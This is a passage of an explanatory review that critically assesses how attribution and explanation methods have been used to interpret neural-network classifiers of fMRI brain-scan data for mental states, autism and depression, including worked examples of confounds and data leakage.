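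Redundancy can explain why a faithful map is incomplete, but it doesn't fully explain why the gradient maps were more complete, because the gradient is also zero at any voxel the network doesn't use.

The faithfulness test may have contributed to the split. The gradient and SmoothGrad scores are absolute values, so they rank evidence against a state as highly as evidence for it. Suppose a linear model gives four voxels weights of 3, −3, 2 and −1, each voxel has an activity of 1, and a positive total means the correct answer. The total is 1. The gradient ranks the voxels with weights 3 and −3 first, and removing them leaves the total at 1. Gradient times input ranks the voxels with weights 3 and 2 first, and removing them lowers the total to −4, which makes the answer wrong. Gradient times input therefore looks far more faithful, although both sets of scores describe the model correctly. Removing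 only the supporting evidence could also partly explain why accuracy sometimes fell below chance in the experiment.

The results for random weights fit the earlier finding that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into an explanation. DeepLift SHAP may have avoided this because it multiplies by the difference between one scan and others. A voxel that is equally active in everyone then contributes nothing, however active it is.

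Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepLift SHAP for researchers who want to know how a model decides, or DeepLift or Integrated Gradients if DeepLift SHAP is impractical. For researchers who want to know how brain activity relates to mental states, they recommend Guided Backpropagation or the plain gradient. They write in their introduction that DeepLift and Integrated Gradients also did well on the randomisation tests, but this contradicts their own summary of results.

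Their first recommendation has direct support, at least for networks of this kind and when reliance means evidence for the predicted class. The second is harder to accept because its main support is that the gradient maps resemble those from a standard analysis, which researchers could run instead. Thomas and colleagues themselves suggest that simpler models would be enough for many studies with a few mental states and up to about a hundred people. None of their models used connectivity graphs, so the ranking of explainers may not apply to models that do.

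### An autism classifier tested by retraining

Vidya and colleagues used ROAR, which removes high-scoring features and trains a new model, to compare seven explainers on connectivity data. From the 6,670 correlations among 116 brain regions in 884 people from ABIDE, they kept 1,000 correlations. Their classifier was an autoencoder, a network that first learns to compress and reconstruct its input, with a final layer added to predict autism. It was 98.2% accurate.

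One study set between 1% and 99% of the top-ranked correlations to zero and retrained the classifier from scratch each time. Accuracy fell fastest for Integrated Gradients, while LIME did about as well as a random ranking. The study suggests LIME did poorly because it disrupts patterns that span the whole brain. LIME may also have had too few altered copies of each scan, because a linear fit to 1,000 features needs well over 1,000 copies to be stable.

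They then counted how often each region appeared among the top correlations, and repeated the analysis on scans prepared by three different software pipelines. The calcarine sulcus, part of the primary visual cortex, ranked first with all three. Each pipeline's list has 12 regions, and four regions are on every list: the calcarine sulcus on both sides, the right cuneus and the right superior occipital gyrus. Three random lists of 12 would share 0.13 regions on average, so the agreement isn't due to chance.

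But all three pipelines processed the same recordings, so anything peculiar to this group of people, including noise, would survive in all of them. Vidya and colleagues also left out a fourth pipeline because its accuracy was only 93.1%. That is still very high, and its regions would have been a useful comparison.

A larger concern is that Vidya and colleagues used the diagnoses to choose the 1,000 correlations, and do not say whether they repeated the choice within each training set. If they chose the correlations once, using everybody, the test results would be too good. A rough calculation of how much this can matter starts with 884 people in two equal groups and 6,670 independent features of pure noise. The 1,000 features that differ most between the groups are kept, and then five-fold cross-validation trains on four fifths of the people and tests on the rest, five times over. A simple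 classifier that weights each feature by its group difference in the training data would be right about 93% of the time, even though nothing predicts the label. Real correlations aren't independent, which would lower the figure. But Vidya and colleagues report that deep learning models given all the correlations had peaked at 66.8%.

Selection also affects how often each region appears in the results. A region with 40 of its connections among the 1,000 has more chances to appear than a region with five. Comparing each region's count with its number of retained connections would show how much the neural network added.

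Because ROAR trains new models, its results show more directly that the groups differ within this dataset than that the original model relied on the selected features, provided that no test data leaked into the feature selection. The stable ranking from Integrated Gradients is also some evidence of reliance. But Vidya and colleagues' conclusion that the visual cortex is a fundamental marker of autism has to be tested on new people, and they agree that it needs testing on other datasets.

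### A depression classifier with two datasets

Gallo, El-Gazzar and colleagues (2023), in *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder*, trained GNNs and simpler classifiers separately on two collections of brain scans, one of 2,338 people in China and one of 1,039 people from many countries. When tested on people who weren't in the training data, the classifiers averaged 61% accuracy. Gallo and colleagues say that earlier small studies averaged 84%, and attribute the difference mainly to the greater variety of patients and scanners in large collections.

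The researchers applied two explanation methods to the GNNs. GNNExplainer listed the ten most influential connections in each dataset, and four appeared on both lists. Three of these join a region to its counterpart on the other side of the brain (the thalamus, supramarginal gyrus and medial frontal cortex), and the fourth joins two visual areas.

Two random lists of ten from all 6,216 possible connections would almost never overlap. But if the explainer tended to pick connections between counterparts, the overlap would be larger. With 112 regions there are at most 56 such connections, and two random lists of ten drawn from them would share about two. Most of the agreement could therefore come from the graphs. Gallo and colleagues acknowledge that the prominence of these connections may reflect how they constructed the GNN's layers.

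They also deleted each region's list of correlations in turn and measured the loss of accuracy, averaged over ten rounds of training and testing.

| Deleted region | Loss, international dataset | Loss, Chinese dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Thalamus | 6.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Heschl's gyrus (hearing) | 6.0 points | 4.1 points |

This is better evidence of reliance. The classifier's 61% accuracy is only 11 points above chance, so the thalamus accounts for around half of its advantage. Testing every region the same way also makes the comparison fair. If anything, the test may understate the effect, because a deleted region's correlations still appear in the other regions' lists.

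Gallo and colleagues emphasise the thalamus because it is the only region that stood out under both methods in both datasets. But Heschl's gyrus did almost as well on the deletion test, the more informative of the two, and they say little about it in their conclusions.

They conclude that stronger thalamic connections drove the classifications. Neither explanation method shows whether a connection is stronger or weaker in patients, so the claim that these connections are stronger comes from separate comparisons between the groups. In the Chinese dataset, the thalamus had stronger connections with many regions in patients, although the average difference was only 0.12 standard deviations. GNNExplainer picked out the connection between the left and right thalamus, which was weaker in patients. In the international dataset, the pattern looked similar, but the thalamic differences did not remain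 significant after correction for the number of tests.

There is evidence that the GNNs relied on the thalamus in both datasets, and reasonable evidence of a small group difference in one. It is less clear whether they relied on the same signal in both, because GNNs trained on one dataset and tested on the other reached only 54% and 56%. Different scanners, software and populations could explain these low results, but the GNNs may also have used different signals from the thalamus in each dataset.

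Another depression classifier, in *Effective connectivity signatures in major depressive disorder* (2023), instead drew most of its 97 selected features from the cerebellum. It used estimates of how strongly each brain region influences the others.

### Shapley values for functional networks

In *Characterizing dynamic functional connectivity subnetwork contributions in narrative classification with Shapley values*, Rossi, Aeschlimann and colleagues (2025) used whole functional networks as the players in their Shapley calculation, whereas Li and colleagues had used single regions. Their scans came from 31 people who each watched eight short films and heard eight audio stories. Half of the stories were set in an airport and half in a restaurant.

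For each story, Rossi and colleagues divided the scan into eight time windows and calculated the correlations among 100 brain regions in each window. A small convolutional network distinguished films from audio with 95.7% accuracy and airports from restaurants with 79.4% accuracy.

The value function was the model's accuracy when it received only the functional networks in a given coalition. To hide a network, the researchers set all of its regions' correlations to zero, including those with regions in other networks. They had first rescaled the data so that the average was zero, which makes the altered scans less unlike the model's training data. Seven networks form only 128 coalitions, so they calculated exact Shapley values. For a finer division into 17 networks, they sampled 100 coalitions.

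A model that receives no information is right half the time, so the Shapley values for airports and restaurants must add up to about 29 percentage points of accuracy. That is an average of 4.2 points for each of the seven networks.

As with other totals, larger networks have an advantage. Suppose every connection added equally to accuracy. A network would then get full credit for its internal connections and half the credit for each connection to another network. For a network of n regions out of 100, this comes to

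n(n − 1)/2 + n(100 − n)/2 = 99n/2,

which is exactly n% of the 4,950 connections. A network of 24 regions would get 24% of the credit and a network of five would get 5%, although no connection was special. Prominence in this sense is easy to correct for, by comparing each network's share of the score with its share of the regions.

Rossi and colleagues report that the temporal parietal network played a notable role in telling airports from restaurants. They link this network to attention driven by incoming sensations, and suggest that people understand stories partly from the bottom up, not only by applying prior knowledge.

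The scores are good evidence of what the model relies on, since they measure effects on its accuracy, and Rossi and colleagues averaged them over 15 rounds of training with different random splits. They are much weaker evidence of how people understand stories. All 31 people received the same 16 stories, and Rossi and colleagues describe their splits only as random. If they divided the recordings without keeping each story together, the training data included other people's scans of every test story. The model could then have learned to recognise 16 particular stories instead of two kinds of place. When they shuffled the time windows and retrained the model, accuracy for airports and restaurants fell from 79.4% to 57.7%. Accuracy would fall whether the model used each story's own timeline or the typical sequence of events in an airport. Holding out whole stories for testing would help separate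 these explanations.

The way researchers divide scans can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy. In *Machine Learning on Dynamic Functional Connectivity* (2024), one GNN had an accuracy of 26.8% on working-memory tasks when the first and second scans were kept separate, and 69.0% under another division of the data.

### Do the scores repeat?

*Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* notes that explanations of trained networks can be unreliable, partly because they may change when researchers train the same network again. This problem seems to have been small for Thomas and colleagues, whose maps varied little across ten trained networks. However, they trained those networks on data from nearly the same people and made the maps from the same test scans.

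Agreement between cross-validation folds has a similar weakness. *Effective connectivity signatures in major depressive disorder* counts features that rank highly in at least three of five folds. Any two of the five training sets have 75% of their people in common, so they also share much of the same noise. Suppose an importance map is the sum of a true pattern with a variance of 1 and sampling noise with a variance of 3. Maps from two folds would have a correlation of

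(1 + 0.75 · 3) / (1 + 3) = 0.81,

while maps from two entirely new groups of people would have a correlation of 1/4 = 0.25. An explanation that looks stable within one study could therefore change a great deal in the next.

Weights are especially unstable when regions are correlated. In ordinary linear regression with two regions that have a correlation of 0.95, the weights vary about 3.2 times as much from sample to sample as they would if the regions were uncorrelated. Haufe's transformation, which turns weights into activation patterns, should help. In the earlier example, A and B were always equal, so the models A, B and 11A − 10B gave the same output. Their weights have nothing in common:

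| Model | Weights of A and B | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 11A − 10B | 11, −10 | 1, 1 |

The activation patterns agree perfectly, but only because they no longer show how the models differ. This makes them more useful as a biomarker but less useful for auditing one classifier.

*Fusion Learning from Dynamic Functional Connectivity* (2026) instead compares Shapley values between groups. It treats a connection as potentially related to autism if its Shapley values are consistently high in autistic people and low in controls. In a linear model with marginal filling, the difference between the two groups' average Shapley values is the connection's weight times the difference between the groups' average values for that connection. This is zero if the model ignores the connection or if the groups don't differ on it, so the comparison excludes suppressors.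 That makes it more useful for finding biomarkers than a ranking by absolute Shapley values, which would include them. But a connection can pass this test and still have nothing to do with autism if the groups differ for some other reason.

### Head motion and scanner site

Head motion is a possible reason, because it changes the measured correlations between regions and patients may move more than controls. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a classifier could recognise patients by their movement. They compare this to a study of chest X-rays in which networks trained to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise the hospital system and department. Attribution methods revealed that problem because they showed what the networks used.

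The site of a scan could help a classifier in the same way if some sites recruited more patients than others. In Vidya and colleagues' data, 38 of the 61 people at Utah were autistic, compared with 12 of 39 at the Kennedy Krieger Institute. A classifier that identified only the site and always predicted the more common group there would be right for 499 of the 884 people, or 56.4%, compared with 53.8% for always predicting "control". So differences in recruitment can't explain an accuracy of 98.2%, although the model might still use signs of the scanner in other ways, for example to correct other features.

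Vidya and colleagues also excluded people whose heads moved by more than 0.2 mm on average between successive images, and accuracy rose from 91% to 98.2%. This is some evidence that the model didn't depend mainly on large movements, because otherwise its accuracy should have fallen. Smaller movements could still differ between the groups. Trying to predict the diagnosis from the motion measurements alone would show how much information about the diagnosis they contain.

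Weak classifiers are more vulnerable to confounds such as head motion. If average head motion differed between patients and controls by 0.56 standard deviations, a classifier that used only head motion would reach 61% accuracy, which is what Gallo and colleagues report for depression. They removed the effects of motion, site, age and sex before comparing the groups' connections, but don't mention doing so for the classifiers. Adjusting the scans for differences between sites had little effect on the classifiers' accuracy, which is some evidence that site differences don't explain it, but motion still might. Accuracy also ranged from 48% to 87% between sites, so one explanation for the whole dataset may not describe the model's behaviour at each site.

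Researchers could test whether a classifier relies on differences between scanning sites by training it on all sites but one and testing it on the last. To test for the influence of head motion, they could train a second network to predict motion from the same scans. If the explanations for both networks highlighted the same connections, those connections might be important for some reason other than the diagnosis.

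Wakefulness is harder to rule out. Gallo and colleagues cite evidence that the thalamus becomes less connected to the cortex in light sleep, and suggest that depressed people may be unusually vigilant in the scanner. If more of the controls had dozed off, the thalamus would look more strongly connected in patients. The classifier would then be using a real difference between the groups, and deletion and retraining would both confirm it. Only a separate measure of wakefulness during the scan, such as an electrical recording of brain activity, could show whether the difference came from depression or from wakefulness.
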